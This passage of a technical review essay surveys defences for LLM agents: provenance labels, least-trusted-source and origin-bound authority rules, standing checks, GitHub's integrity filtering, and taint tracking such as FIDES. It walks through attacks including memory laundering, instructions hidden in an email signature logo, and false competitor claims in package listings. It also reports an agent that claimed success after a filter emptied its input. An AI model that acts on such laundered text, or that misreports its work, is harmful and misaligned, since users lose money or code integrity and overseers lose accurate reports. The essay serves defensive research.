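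Six models wrote the memories: four versions of Qwen2.5, the largest with 14 billion parameters, plus Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With memories from the largest Qwen model and no defence, 93.3 per cent of the attacks in a set of 30 synthetic cases succeeded. A filter for typical injection phrases made no difference because the rewriting had removed those phrases. A broader content filter, which looked for web addresses and payment terms among other things, reduced the attack success rate to 20.0 per cent but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. It stopped none of the attacks that used more indirect wording.

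The researchers also built 726 cases from records of agent runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks. Every attack in this set succeeded without a defence, and 51.8 per cent still succeeded with the content filter, which also blocked 22.7 per cent of the legitimate actions.

In another set based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded much less often, between 5.2 and 49.0 per cent of the time depending on which model wrote the memories. Yet 95.8 to 100 per cent of the memories presented the attacker's content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation. The low success rates are not very reassuring, because the unprotected agent also rarely completed legitimate actions in this set, managing 4.2 per cent of them with memories from the largest Qwen model. A more capable agent might act on the same memories.

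All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote pairs of conversations in which the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle, comes from the user in one and from another source in the other. The researchers tested each model with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing memory software.

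In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some claims with more authority than their source allowed. In the remaining one, it stored none of the claims from other sources. On average, the models left out 74.0 per cent of such claims, stored 17.8 per cent with too much authority and stored 8.2 per cent with the proper limits. The newer models therefore avoided many errors by leaving claims out, and about two-thirds of the claims they kept had too much authority.

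*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found the same problem without an attacker. Hu marked the authorisation for a set of requests as unverified, passed the requests through a summariser and a memory compressor, and asked other models to approve or refuse them. The models accepted at most 5 per cent of the risky requests when the mark was intact, but 57 to 81 per cent after summary and compression. Even with the mark intact, the models did not reliably distinguish risky requests from safe ones, since one of them also refused every safe request.

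A better summariser preserved the warning's wording in 98 per cent of cases, but the models that decided on requests still approved 43 to 48 per cent of the risky ones. Typical summaries put the authorisation first and the warning in a separate sentence after it. Naming the source was also a weak substitute for the warning. One model approved 87 per cent of the risky requests when the note attributed the report of authorisation to the requester, compared with 16 per cent when the note was marked "UNVERIFIED".

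### The least-trusted-source rule

Xu and colleagues propose storing a memory's provenance in separate fields that the model writing the memory cannot change. Write q for a claim in a memory and supp(q) for the sources that support it. Their rule is

authority(q) ≤ min { authority(s) : s ∈ supp(q) }

unless the platform has recorded an event, such as a confirmation by the user, that raises the claim's authority. They use six levels, which can be numbered as unknown (0), external (1), trusted tool (2), user history (3), confirmed by the user (4) and system (5).

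Before the agent acts, software outside the model identifies the memories behind the proposed action and compares their level with the level the action requires. Looking something up requires level 1, and opening a saved workflow requires level 3. Sending a message, deleting a file, making a payment or changing a password requires level 4.

Suppose Ana confirms that her assistant should pay the project's designer, and an email then supplies the number of a bank account. The assistant stores the memory "Ana pays the designer at account 4417." That Ana wants to pay the designer rests on her confirmation alone, so this claim has level 4. That the payment should go to account 4417 depends on both sources:

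min(4, 1) = 1

A payment requires level 4, so the software blocks it until Ana confirms the account. Without the rule, an attacker who sent the email could have redirected a payment that Ana wanted to make.

The rule can be too strict when two sources support a claim independently. If Ana tells the assistant the address of the test server, the claim has level 3. If a web page later gives the same address, the minimum falls to 1, although Ana's statement was enough by itself. An attacker could make true memories less usable by repeating them. A more precise rule would take the minimum only over sources that a claim needs in combination, but the software would have to track which sources are needed together.

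With this defence in place, none of the unauthorised high-risk actions in the main evaluation went through, including those in the 629 attacks among the AgentDojo records. Xu and colleagues say this result depends on intact platform labels and on risk policies fixed before the tests. When they forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, 8.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and when they mislabelled 10 per cent of the risky actions as harmless reading, 11.2 per cent did. They exclude attacks that trick a user into giving a real confirmation.

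The test also made the software's decision easy, because every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no malicious one did. The software only had to find and check the right record. The small, older models matter less here, since this check ignores the wording of the memory. They matter more for the figures on how often laundering occurs.

### Authority fixed at the time of writing

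Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, asks which kinds of defence can withstand laundering at all. Louck, who also worked on the package-choice experiment with labelled text, describes three laundering channels:

- The agent summarises an attacker's text in its own words.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied.
- An attacker plants several untrusted items that appear to confirm each other.

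Write D(x) for the authority that a defence gives to memory x, and τ for any series of such steps. Louck calls the defence malleable if

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

for some x and τ, which means that laundering can raise a memory's authority without the consent of anyone trusted.

Louck instead proposes fixing each memory's authority by its origin when it is written. The software determines the origin from the channel through which the text arrived, never from the text itself. A note that the agent derives from a web page keeps the page's low authority, and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input also has low authority. The agent may act on such information only if at least two independent trusted sources support it, such as a company register and a bank, or if the user authorises that particular action.

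Three results support this design. First, any gate that judges a memory by its content, or by a derivation record that rewriting can break, allows an attack in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. Second, recording the origin when a memory is written is necessary, because otherwise an untrusted memory can cause a forbidden action. Third, origin-bound authority, together with the two ways of raising it, is enough to prevent such actions.

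A program called a model checker established these results by examining every reachable state of a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two supporting sources. The sufficient design was safe in all 3,270 reachable states. The checker also confirmed that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Part of the argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions was done by hand. The claim of necessity also applies only to this formal model, so it does not rule out every other possible design.

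None of these checks can verify that the labels are correct. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, the tool's output still gets a trusted label, which is why Louck requires two sources. In a test where two independent sources were both compromised, 67 per cent of attacks succeeded.

Louck also ran attacks on eight language models. Laundered attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a defence and 47 per cent with a defence that tracked derivation. None succeeded with origin-bound authority. In a smaller test with Mem0, an existing memory system that rewrites its notes, the origin labels survived and no attack succeeded.

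The defences by Louck and by Xu and colleagues control what the agent does with a memory, so an untrusted memory can still enter the context and influence an answer. Louck reports that such influence remained high. An author gate could use the same stored labels earlier, when the software retrieves memories, and withhold any memory whose label is below the minimum level. That would protect answers as well as actions, but the agent would also lose any harmless information in the withheld memories.

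### Agents that read each other's posts

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, runs at each minimum level save their memory files in a separate branch, according to GitHub's *Cache Memory*. An "approved" run can read what "approved" and "merged" runs saved, but not what "unapproved" or "none" runs saved. A triage agent that reads strangers' issues therefore can't pass instructions through this memory to a stricter agent that changes code.

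An agent that reads text from untrusted users may still be able to pass it to other agents through a comment. Suppose the calendar team sets its triage agent's minimum level to "none" so that it can read Cy's crash report. The agent posts a summary: "The program crashes when an event has no end time. Workaround: install the helper package." GitHub's automated jobs normally post under the account `github-actions`, which GitHub lists among the recognised bots at the "approved" level. Another agent whose minimum is "approved" can't read Cy's issue, but it can read the summary. The recommendation to install the package has therefore risen from level 0 ("none") to level 2 ("approved").

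This arrangement is close to one GitHub recommends. Its guide to repository maintenance uses a triage agent called Repo Assist as the entry point for new issues, with code-changing agents acting later. The guide sets Repo Assist to "unapproved", which would exclude Cy, but first-time contributors could still get their words into its comments. GitHub also limits Repo Assist to actions the team has declared, so it can't open a pull request unless the team allows it, but a comment is enough to carry a recommendation.

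GitHub Next describes a rule for writing that would prevent this, under which an agent may write only to places whose integrity is no higher than its own. For a comment, this amounts to

L(comment) = min(L(account), m)

where m is the minimum level of the run that wrote it. The triage summary would get min(2, 0) = 0. But the published rules for integrity filtering assign a comment's level by its author and by later endorsements, and do not mention the run that produced it. Unless GitHub applies a check it hasn't documented, the summary is approved text.

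Similar laundering can happen when agents message each other directly. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. One agent extracted the hidden text and passed it on, and the others treated it as an ordinary task from another agent. All 24 attacks succeeded in the unprotected system. None succeeded when the software between the agents and their tools kept its own record of where the data had gone and signed an "untrusted" label with a key the agents did not have. Unsigned labels worked inside a single trusted system but failed after passing through a compromised agent.

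### Three remedies and their costs

A system can store labels outside the text, give a summary the lowest level among its sources, or require a recorded confirmation to raise a level. Zhan and colleagues tested labels and the lowest-level rule, along with simply naming the source in the text. Seven models received a stored memory and a task that depended on it. The average results were:

| What the models received | Unauthorised actions carried out | Authorised actions carried out |
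|---|---|---|
| Memory without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source named in the memory's text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Every memory labelled with the lowest level in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Separate, correct label for each memory | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source named in the text, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Correct labels stopped most unauthorised actions without reducing usefulness. But the models still had to follow the labels, and GPT-5.4 mini carried out 33.1 per cent of the unauthorised actions when it had only the label to guide it. Software that checks the label outside the model avoids this problem.

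It is difficult to give each memory the right label and preserve that label. Zhan and colleagues tested a complete system in which a model identified the message each memory came from, and fixed rules then turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, while authorised ones stayed at about 40 per cent. But the labelling model reads the same text as the agent, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

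Every program that handles the memory must also preserve its labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product in which the step that merged notes copied only a fixed list of fields and silently dropped other provenance data. The developers now use automated tests to check that this data survives. If the software treats missing labels as untrusted, such a bug makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. When Xu and colleagues removed 20 per cent of the provenance labels, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4 per cent of the confirmed actions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further and store evidence and claims as separate kinds of record, which also improved their agents' answers to questions about sources.

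Giving everything the lowest level is simpler, because the software needs to know only what the agent has read, not which source supports which claim. But in Zhan and colleagues' results, one untrusted message lowers the level of every memory from the same conversation, including what the user said, and the agent can then do almost nothing with those memories. GitHub's separate branches have a similar drawback, since a note that a triage agent takes from Ana's comment is as inaccessible to the stricter agents as one it takes from Cy's issue. Applying the rule to each claim, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem but requires the more detailed labels.

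A recorded procedure for raising a memory's authority restores some of the agent's lost usefulness. In Louck's tests, the agent completed 96 per cent of legitimate tasks when trusted sources could raise a memory's authority, and 77 per cent when nothing could. Yocam and colleagues report a similar improvement, from 67 to 100 per cent, with an audited procedure for promoting data.

When no trusted source can vouch for the information, the user has to confirm it, which takes attention. Xu and colleagues found that one confirmation was enough to recover each of 50 blocked actions, but they did not measure how carefully people would read such requests after months of use. Invariant Labs noted that many users already choose "Always Allow" for tool calls.

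A confirmation should therefore cover as little as possible. Louck's version is valid once, for a particular tool, value and amount, so an attacker cannot change the bank account after the user has agreed. The request should also show where the information originally came from. Ana will probably agree if the assistant asks whether to follow her team's usual setup, but she has a reason to check if it asks whether to install a package that a web page recommended three weeks ago.

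## False claims by permitted authors and useful text from excluded ones

Even if every label is correct, an author gate can let in text that misleads the agent and keep out text it needs. A permitted author may be mistaken or dishonest, and an excluded one may be the only person who has seen a bug.

### One false sentence in a package listing

Suppose Ana asks an agent to choose a new date library for the calendar program. The agent searches a package registry, a public catalogue of code where publishers describe their own packages. None of these publishers has write access to the calendar repository, so a gate that required it would withhold every description. For the agent to make a well-informed choice, the operator has to admit each publisher as the author of their own listing.

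The package-choice experiment by Louck and colleagues shows what a dishonest publisher can do with that permission. In one test case, an agent chooses between two rival packages, connreef and poolwarden. The registry's records favour connreef, which has a release fourteen months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's description calls it the maintained successor and says "the connreef line was frozen upstream", and the agent chooses poolwarden. The quoted sentence gives no instruction, and the publisher posted it openly under their own account, so a filter for injected commands and a check on the author's identity would both let it through.

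The researchers wrote 24 such pairs across registries for Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. Each pair came in three versions, in which the registry's records favoured the honest package narrowly, moderately or strongly. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chose the wrong package in all 72 cases when the false sentence was included and in none when it was left out.

Better evidence of identity barely helped. Naming each publisher made no difference, and a valid cryptographic signature reduced the number of wrong choices only to 69. Half of the replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature proves only who published the package. A warning that nobody had checked claims about other packages worked better, but the attack still succeeded in 51 cases.

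### Standing

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether an author is entitled to make claims about a particular subject, which they call standing. Write s for the author, u for the party that the claim is about, and p for the kind of claim. The author has standing if

s = u or s ∈ Authority(p)

where Authority(p) is the set of parties that the registry has designated for claims of that kind. The publisher of poolwarden may therefore describe poolwarden, but only connreef's own publisher, the registry or another designated party may declare connreef abandoned. The software does not have to find out whether connreef really is abandoned.

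This is close to the "controls" rule in Abadi and colleagues' logic, which trusts a principal on particular statements. That logic starts from statements whose speaker and content are explicit, but a package description is marketing prose, so Louck and colleagues use a language model to find claims about competing packages. When an author lacks standing to make a claim, the software deletes the sentence containing it and the agent decides without it.

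Across two agent models, 131 of 144 attacks succeeded without a defence. The standing check stopped 130 of them and changed none of 348 choices between real packages with honest descriptions. Deleting every description stopped all 131 but changed 40 of those 348 choices. The check did little harm mainly because honest publishers seldom write about their rivals. In a larger sample of 645 pairs of real listings, it flagged only six.

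The researchers then tried the attack on thirteen more models. It succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7 per cent), ranging from none of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. When the software deleted the false sentence, 44 of those 426 attacks still succeeded (10.3 per cent, or about 5 per cent of all decisions). The researchers had predicted that at most one model would remain vulnerable, but seven did. In 28 of the 426 decisions, the models still chose the attacker's package after the software had deleted the whole description, so the false claim did not cause some of these failures. One model repeatedly mistook the earlier of two release dates for the later one.

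Standing also lets publishers lie about their own packages, so the check doesn't stop ToolHijacker, an attack that optimises a tool's description of itself. The one attack of the 131 that survived the check included a second sentence about the attacker's own package. The check also misses the Criteria Attack, which plants a rule for making the choice. For example, a listing could say that a good date library must include its own time-zone data. That sentence names no competitor, but it could still decide which library the agent chooses.

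Unlike an author gate, the standing check needs a model to read the text. An early version of the component that selects sentences to delete followed a task written in the material it was inspecting. When the researchers instructed it to ignore that task, it deleted the user's own criterion in 6 of 28 removals. They fixed this by changing how they supplied the task.

The check can also delete a true warning. If Ben reports that the helper package is malware, the check can remove his report because it is a claim about someone else's product. Louck and colleagues consider this the most important risk in practice, and recommend designating recognised security teams to make such claims. This would protect a team's advisory, but not a first report from an ordinary user like Ben.

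Standing would also be useful inside a repository. Ana's write access is a good reason to accept her account of how the calendar program works, but not her statement that the security team has approved the helper package. An ordinary author gate gives both statements level 2. With a standing rule, the approval statement would count only if it came from the security team.

### Claims that a source cannot establish

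A tool's response can mix information from several sources, each reliable on different matters. In an example from *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a food-ordering agent has to find the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates Honest Bowl 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9. Restaurants write their own tags, which are meant for details such as the type of food, but Attacker Noodles uses one to claim a platform rating of 4.9. The agent relies on the tag and orders from Attacker Noodles.

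An author gate that treats the whole response as the platform's text would admit the false rating. The researchers call the fault provenance overreach, because a restaurant has no authority over the platform's ratings, whether or not its claim is true. PIPES, their defence, checks each part of a response before the agent reads it:

- Does the part contain the kind of information that belongs there? A tag may describe a dish but may not report a rating.
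- Does it contradict a more trusted source? The tag conflicts with the platform's own figure of 3.9.

Ordinary code checks numbers and other fixed formats, and a language model checks free text. An email can be about anything, so the model's check of emails also depends on why the agent opened the inbox. If the agent is looking for a login code from GitHub, PIPES checks for a code sent from GitHub's address. In the experiments, the software removed any part that failed either check.

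The researchers tested PIPES on six sets of tasks, including food delivery, travel booking and work on GitHub. The attacker was a language model that had ten attempts at each case and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The averages over the six sets were:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with PIPES | Score on ordinary tasks, without and with PIPES |
|---|---|---|
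| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7%, 2.3% | 90.6%, 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6%, 1.1% | 84.0%, 86.5% |

A second model that reviewed each action before the agent acted performed much worse on the delivery, in-store and travel tasks. With Gemma as the agent, 29 to 50 per cent of attacks on these tasks still succeeded. An order from Attacker Noodles appears reasonable if the reviewing model also treats the false 4.9 rating as true.

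PIPES needs written rules for what each field may contain. Existing tools do not supply these rules, so Kariyappa and colleagues had to write their own from documentation and sample data. PIPES also lets a false statement through if it belongs in its field, comes from the expected source and does not contradict more trusted information. For example, a restaurant could still describe a very spicy dish as mild.

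The same approach would suit the release notes that Dependabot copies into its pull requests. The date library's maintainers know what they changed, but they cannot establish that the calendar program needs no further tests. A rule could admit the list of changes and remove the advice about testing, so the reviewing agent would lose less information than if the gate withheld all the notes.

### Work that consists of reading strangers

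Premise 5 of the argument for author gates is that the agent does not need the excluded text. This is false for a support agent, which works almost entirely from customers' messages, and for a spam detector, which has to read spam. It is also false for much of the help that open-source maintainers want. GitHub surveyed more than 500 of them and found that 60 per cent wanted AI help with triage, 30 per cent with finding duplicate issues and 10 per cent with spam.

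GitHub recommends a minimum level for each kind of work. In the calendar thread, its advice would have these effects:

| Work | Recommended minimum | Discussion the agent would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code or applying changes | merged or approved | Cy's report and Ben's fix, plus Ana's comment at "merged" |
| Responding to maintainers and trusted contributors | approved | Cy's report and Ben's fix |
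| Triage and planning with the community | unapproved | Cy's report |
| Spam detection and analysis of public data | none | Nothing |

It is reasonable to set these levels by how much harm the agent could do, but an agent with a lot of authority may need a stranger's text as much as any other agent does. To fix the crash, an agent needs both the ability to change code and Cy's account of what happened. GitHub's maintenance guide says that its triage agent, Repo Assist, reads everything, "so nothing is silently ignored", but then sets its minimum to "unapproved", which excludes people like Cy.

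In GitHub's own Agentic Workflows repository, the filter removed content 1,543 times in 52 runs over a week, according to an automated summary of 19 March 2026, GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026). (DIFC, decentralised information flow control, is the security model behind the filter.) A triage workflow and a moderation workflow accounted for 80 per cent of these removals. GitHub's report of 1 April, which has the same title, counted 439 removals in 13 runs, 72 per cent of them from two triage workflows. The same issue is counted again each time an agent requests it, and two issues came up in nearly every run of some workflows.

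### When an agent doesn't know that text is missing

When a gate shortens a thread without notice, the agent may also misread what remains.

Suppose Ana assigns the Copilot cloud agent to Cy's issue, which reports the crash and suggests the helper package. Ben posts his three-line fix. Ana tries it and replies, "I tested this and it works. Please apply it." Copilot reads the issue and Ana's reply but not Ben's comment, because Ben has no write access. The only fix Copilot sees is the helper package, so "this" seems to refer to it. Copilot may then install Cy's package because of Ana's approval, although she approved Ben's fix. This mistake can happen without an attack, even when the gate labels every author correctly.

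A bug report on the gateway that filters text for Agentic Workflows describes two real cases. In the first, according to GitHub, a user started an agent to work on a particular issue, but the filter withheld that issue. The agent received an empty list, concluded that there were no open issues, then sorted unrelated issues and reported success. In the second, an agent called Repo Assist looked for a monthly report it had posted earlier. The filter withheld the report, so the agent created a duplicate.

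Since GitHub's *gateway* (2026), a change merged on 23 April, an agent that requests a single item withheld by the filter receives an error stating that the item exists but is not accessible. If the filter removes items from a list, the gateway adds a notice marked "[Filtered]". GitHub's reference documentation still describes the agent as simply receiving fewer results.

The notice should keep the agent from mistaking a filtered list for an empty one. It is less useful in a busy public repository, where most lists will have something removed and the agent cannot tell whether it has missed spam or a fix. Marking where each comment was removed would be more informative. A marker between Cy's issue and Ana's reply would show the agent that Ana might be referring to something it could not read. The marker should leave out the author's username, because a stranger can choose that text too.

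### How much success a gate costs

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many tasks an agent fails because of an author gate. GitHub's reports count the items removed, but not how many of them mattered. Experiments on related defences give some idea.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that replaces reviews, comments and other outside content on web pages with labelled placeholders. An agent can ask a separate model about the hidden text, but it can receive only a restricted answer, such as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. On ten websites built for the test, three agents completed about as many tasks as they did with the full pages, even though half of the tasks depended on hidden text. On a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, they completed fewer tasks with masking, but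 made up the difference when a user could approve free-text answers.

This is encouraging, but an author gate does not let the agent ask about the text the gate has removed. An answer limited to a number or a date could report how many people have seen the crash, but it could not convey Ben's fix, which is three lines of code.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that strict isolation makes it impossible to do any task that depends on untrusted data. On one benchmark, their agent completed 86.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.5 per cent for an earlier design whose planning model never sees the screen. The gap is larger than hiding strangers' text alone would produce, because the earlier design also hides trusted parts of the screen from the planning model.

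Their agent can accept a value from an untrusted source after checking it against a trusted one. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that has not seen the name uses trusted sources, which may include the planning model's own knowledge, to work out which answers to expect. Ordinary code then checks whether "termcolor" matches one of them. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot manipulate the component into accepting a different name.

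The method works only if a trusted source already has the answer. It could confirm the name of a well-known package, but no trusted source had any information about Cy's crash before Cy reported it. Outside reports are valuable in large part because they contain information the project does not yet have.

### Less noise to read

Excluding text can also help an agent. GitHub Next says poor comments can confuse an agent and waste tokens even when nobody intends an attack. GitHub says that setting the minimum to "approved" can greatly reduce how much text an agent reads in a busy repository, though it gives no figures.

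In the web experiment, about 15 per cent of tasks cost less with the outside content hidden, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter. But the typical cost per task rose to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original, partly because of the queries to the second model. An author gate doesn't need those queries, so it would probably save more.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) studied an agent memory that ranks notes partly by how trusted their source is. In one test collection, about 94 per cent of the untrusted notes were harmless, so the "untrusted" label was a poor indicator of malice. Giving untrusted notes less weight still made the agent's answers more accurate. However, none of the harmless untrusted notes contained evidence needed to answer the questions, so the test could show the benefit of removing distractions but could not measure the harm from losing useful information.

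An author gate does not filter by relevance either. It would keep a comment in which Ana only thanks everyone for their patience, and remove Ben's fix. The gate does save work for an agent that needs only insiders' text, such as one that updates documentation from changes the team has already accepted. For a triage agent, it can waste more work than it saves, since GitHub's agents repeatedly ran on issues they could not open.

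### The price of human approval

When an author gate excludes a useful item, a maintainer can readmit it with an approval label or a reaction. This works well for single items. If Ana has already read and tested Ben's fix, approving his comment takes a second, and the agent doesn't have to guess what she meant.

Approval works less well for a whole backlog, because someone has to read each item first. If outsiders post 60 items a day and each takes two minutes to read, approval takes two hours a day. GitHub Next itself calls it impractical for maintainers to check everything an agent reads. Sorting through outsiders' posts is also the work most surveyed maintainers wanted to hand over to AI.

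Reviewers under that kind of pressure may start approving items without reading them. Seip and colleagues warn of this "confirmation fatigue", in which people accept repeated security requests automatically. Approving an item unread is worse than not approving it, because the gate then treats a stranger's text as trusted. An attacker can also add to the queue with almost no effort.

GitHub's April report suggests approving the issues that its agents keep failing to read, or automating approval for issues that meet certain quality criteria. Automation would save time, but if the software judged quality from an issue's wording, an attacker could get approval by writing a good bug report. Author gates were meant to avoid this weakness.

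A team can limit its review work by approving text only when an agent is about to act on it. A triage agent that can only suggest labels may read everything, and a maintainer then chooses which bug to fix next. Ana would read Cy's report and Ben's comment at that point anyway. She can approve Ben's fix with a reaction and describe the crash in her own words, leaving out the helper package.

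## Comparison with taint tracking

An author gate decides what an agent may read. Taint tracking lets the agent read a stranger's text, but marks it as untrusted, carries the mark to whatever the agent derives from it, and blocks risky actions because of the mark. With taint tracking, a single agent could read Cy's crash report and summarise it for Ana, but could not then change the calendar program.

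### Labels and how they combine

Taint tracking is a form of information-flow control, which restricts where information may go after a program has obtained it. Ordinary access control checks each access separately, so a program that may read a secret file and write to a public one can copy the secret into the public file.

Current agent defences still build on the model in Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data has a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may move into class B. A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from data in classes A and B. Denning shows that A ⊕ B has to be the least upper bound of A and B, which is the lowest class into which both may flow. Otherwise, the sum of *a* and *b* might be allowed to go somewhere that *a* could not, and a program could send *a* there by setting *b* to zero.

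For integrity, information may flow from a more trusted level to a less trusted one. With the levels used for the calendar thread, the rules become

A → B if A ≥ B

A ⊕ B = min(A, B)

Anything the agent derives from both Ana's comment (2) and Cy's issue (0) therefore has level 0. Xu and colleagues apply the same minimum to stored memories.

Denning also distinguishes explicit flows from implicit ones. Copying a into b is an explicit flow. The statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" causes an implicit flow, because anyone who knows that b started at 1 can tell from b afterwards whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Agents have implicit flows too. If an agent closes an issue only when Cy's report contains a certain word, Cy influences the action without contributing any text to it.

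### Biba's two rules

In 1977, Ken Biba proposed several policies that use levels to protect integrity. According to Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*, only strict integrity had much lasting influence. It gives a program a fixed integrity level. The program may read only items at or above that level, and may write only to objects at or below it. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains the reading rule by saying that low-integrity information "pollutes" whoever reads it.

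An author gate enforces strict integrity's rule for reading. Many gates don't enforce its rule for writing, so a triage agent that reads text from strangers can post a comment that agents with stricter gates then trust.

Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's own level s each time:

s ← min(s, L(i))

The program may then write only to objects with L(o) ≤ s. Taint tracking for agents follows this rule.

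Suppose the calendar agent starts at level 2 because Ana requested the run. Changing the program requires level 2, adding a label requires level 1, and replying in the thread requires level 0. The two rules then have these effects:

| Rule | Text the agent has read | Agent's level | Change the program | Add a label | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author gate, m = 2 | Ana's comment, bot's pull request | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
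| Low-water mark | Ana's comment, bot's pull request | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-water mark | The same, plus Ben's fix | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low-water mark | The same, plus Cy's issue | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The gate hides Cy's issue from the agent, so the agent never learns about the bug, though it may change the program at any time. Under taint tracking, the agent can read the issue, but doing so lowers its level for the rest of the run, and it can no longer change the program. It could make changes before reading the issue, but it wouldn't yet know about the bug. Reading even one stray comment too early can therefore prevent the agent from completing its task.

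Tracking relies on the same labels as the gate. Ana's comment quotes Cy's sentence about the helper package, and if the whole comment is labeled level 2, the agent may act on that sentence under either rule.

Under Biba's third policy, the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its integrity level. The policy assumes that the program processes its inputs correctly, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Operators make much the same assumption about a language model when they let it read a public thread with all its tools available.

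### GitHub's rules for reading and writing

GitHub's integrity filter uses the strict rule, since a workflow's minimum level stays fixed during a run. Underneath the named levels, GitHub Next describes labels that are sets of tags. Every resource and every agent has one set for secrecy, S, and one for integrity, I. For a resource r and an agent g, whose integrity set I(g) is its minimum, the rules are:

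- g may read r if S(r) ⊆ S(g) and I(r) ⊇ I(g).
- g may write to r if S(r) ⊇ S(g) and I(r) ⊆ I(g).

An agent with access to the private billing repository has billing's tag in its secrecy set. A comment on a public issue lacks that tag, so the writing rule would stop the agent from posting there. This would have prevented the leak in Noma Security's GitLost test, but GitHub does not yet enforce the secrecy rules.

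GitHub divides the work between two components. A guard specific to GitHub's data assigns the tags, and a reference monitor then compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. To cover another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub would have to write a new guard but could leave the monitor unchanged.

The monitor is easier to check because it is simple, but it can't detect when an outsider's text has been given the wrong label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels, and the software that propagates them, among the components a system has to trust. A taint tracker needs more of this trusted software than a filter does, because it has to label everything the agent produces as well as everything it reads.

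### FIDES and the use of hidden variables

A simple tracker soon makes an agent useless, because almost every task involves some untrusted text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, which delays the drop in level by hiding such text from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result in which each field may have its own label. If adding a field to the planner's context would make the context less trusted or more confidential, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
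2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread. To forward three emails to a colleague, for example, it doesn't need to know what they say.
3. If the task requires a summary, a separate model without tools reads the variable. Its answer goes into a new variable that is no more trusted than the text it read.
4. If the planner has to see the text itself, it can inspect the variable. The text then enters the context, and the context takes on the text's label.
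5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels of the context and of the call's arguments with the tool's policy.

A policy can set different trust requirements for different arguments. For sending a message, it might require a trusted context and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body. A policy can also allow very short answers from the separate model. If the planner uses that model to check whether an email requests a meeting, and the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker controls one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction.

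Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The agents completed these percentages of tasks when nobody attacked them:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with tracking and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
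| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered part of what simple tracking lost, except on the travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

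The absence of successful attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that some attack in the benchmark used. This choice probably also exaggerated the drawbacks. If one attack used an email body, they marked every email body as untrusted, including those from colleagues. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders, so a system that looked up authors could have kept many of these emails visible to the planner.

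Hiding text from a planner can mislead it, just as shortening a thread can. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner saw dates and amounts but not descriptions, decided a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the description might have shown that the payment was the rent.

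FIDES also protects the agent's actions better than its answers. By default, it does not check what the agent tells the user, and an email could cause the separate model to return an empty summary. An author gate that excluded the sender would keep that email from affecting the summary.

### Planning around the labels

When a policy check fails, a system can ask a person instead of stopping. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES designed to ask less often. Its planner has access to the label of its own context and the policy of each tool. Before opening a variable, it must state why it needs the text and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

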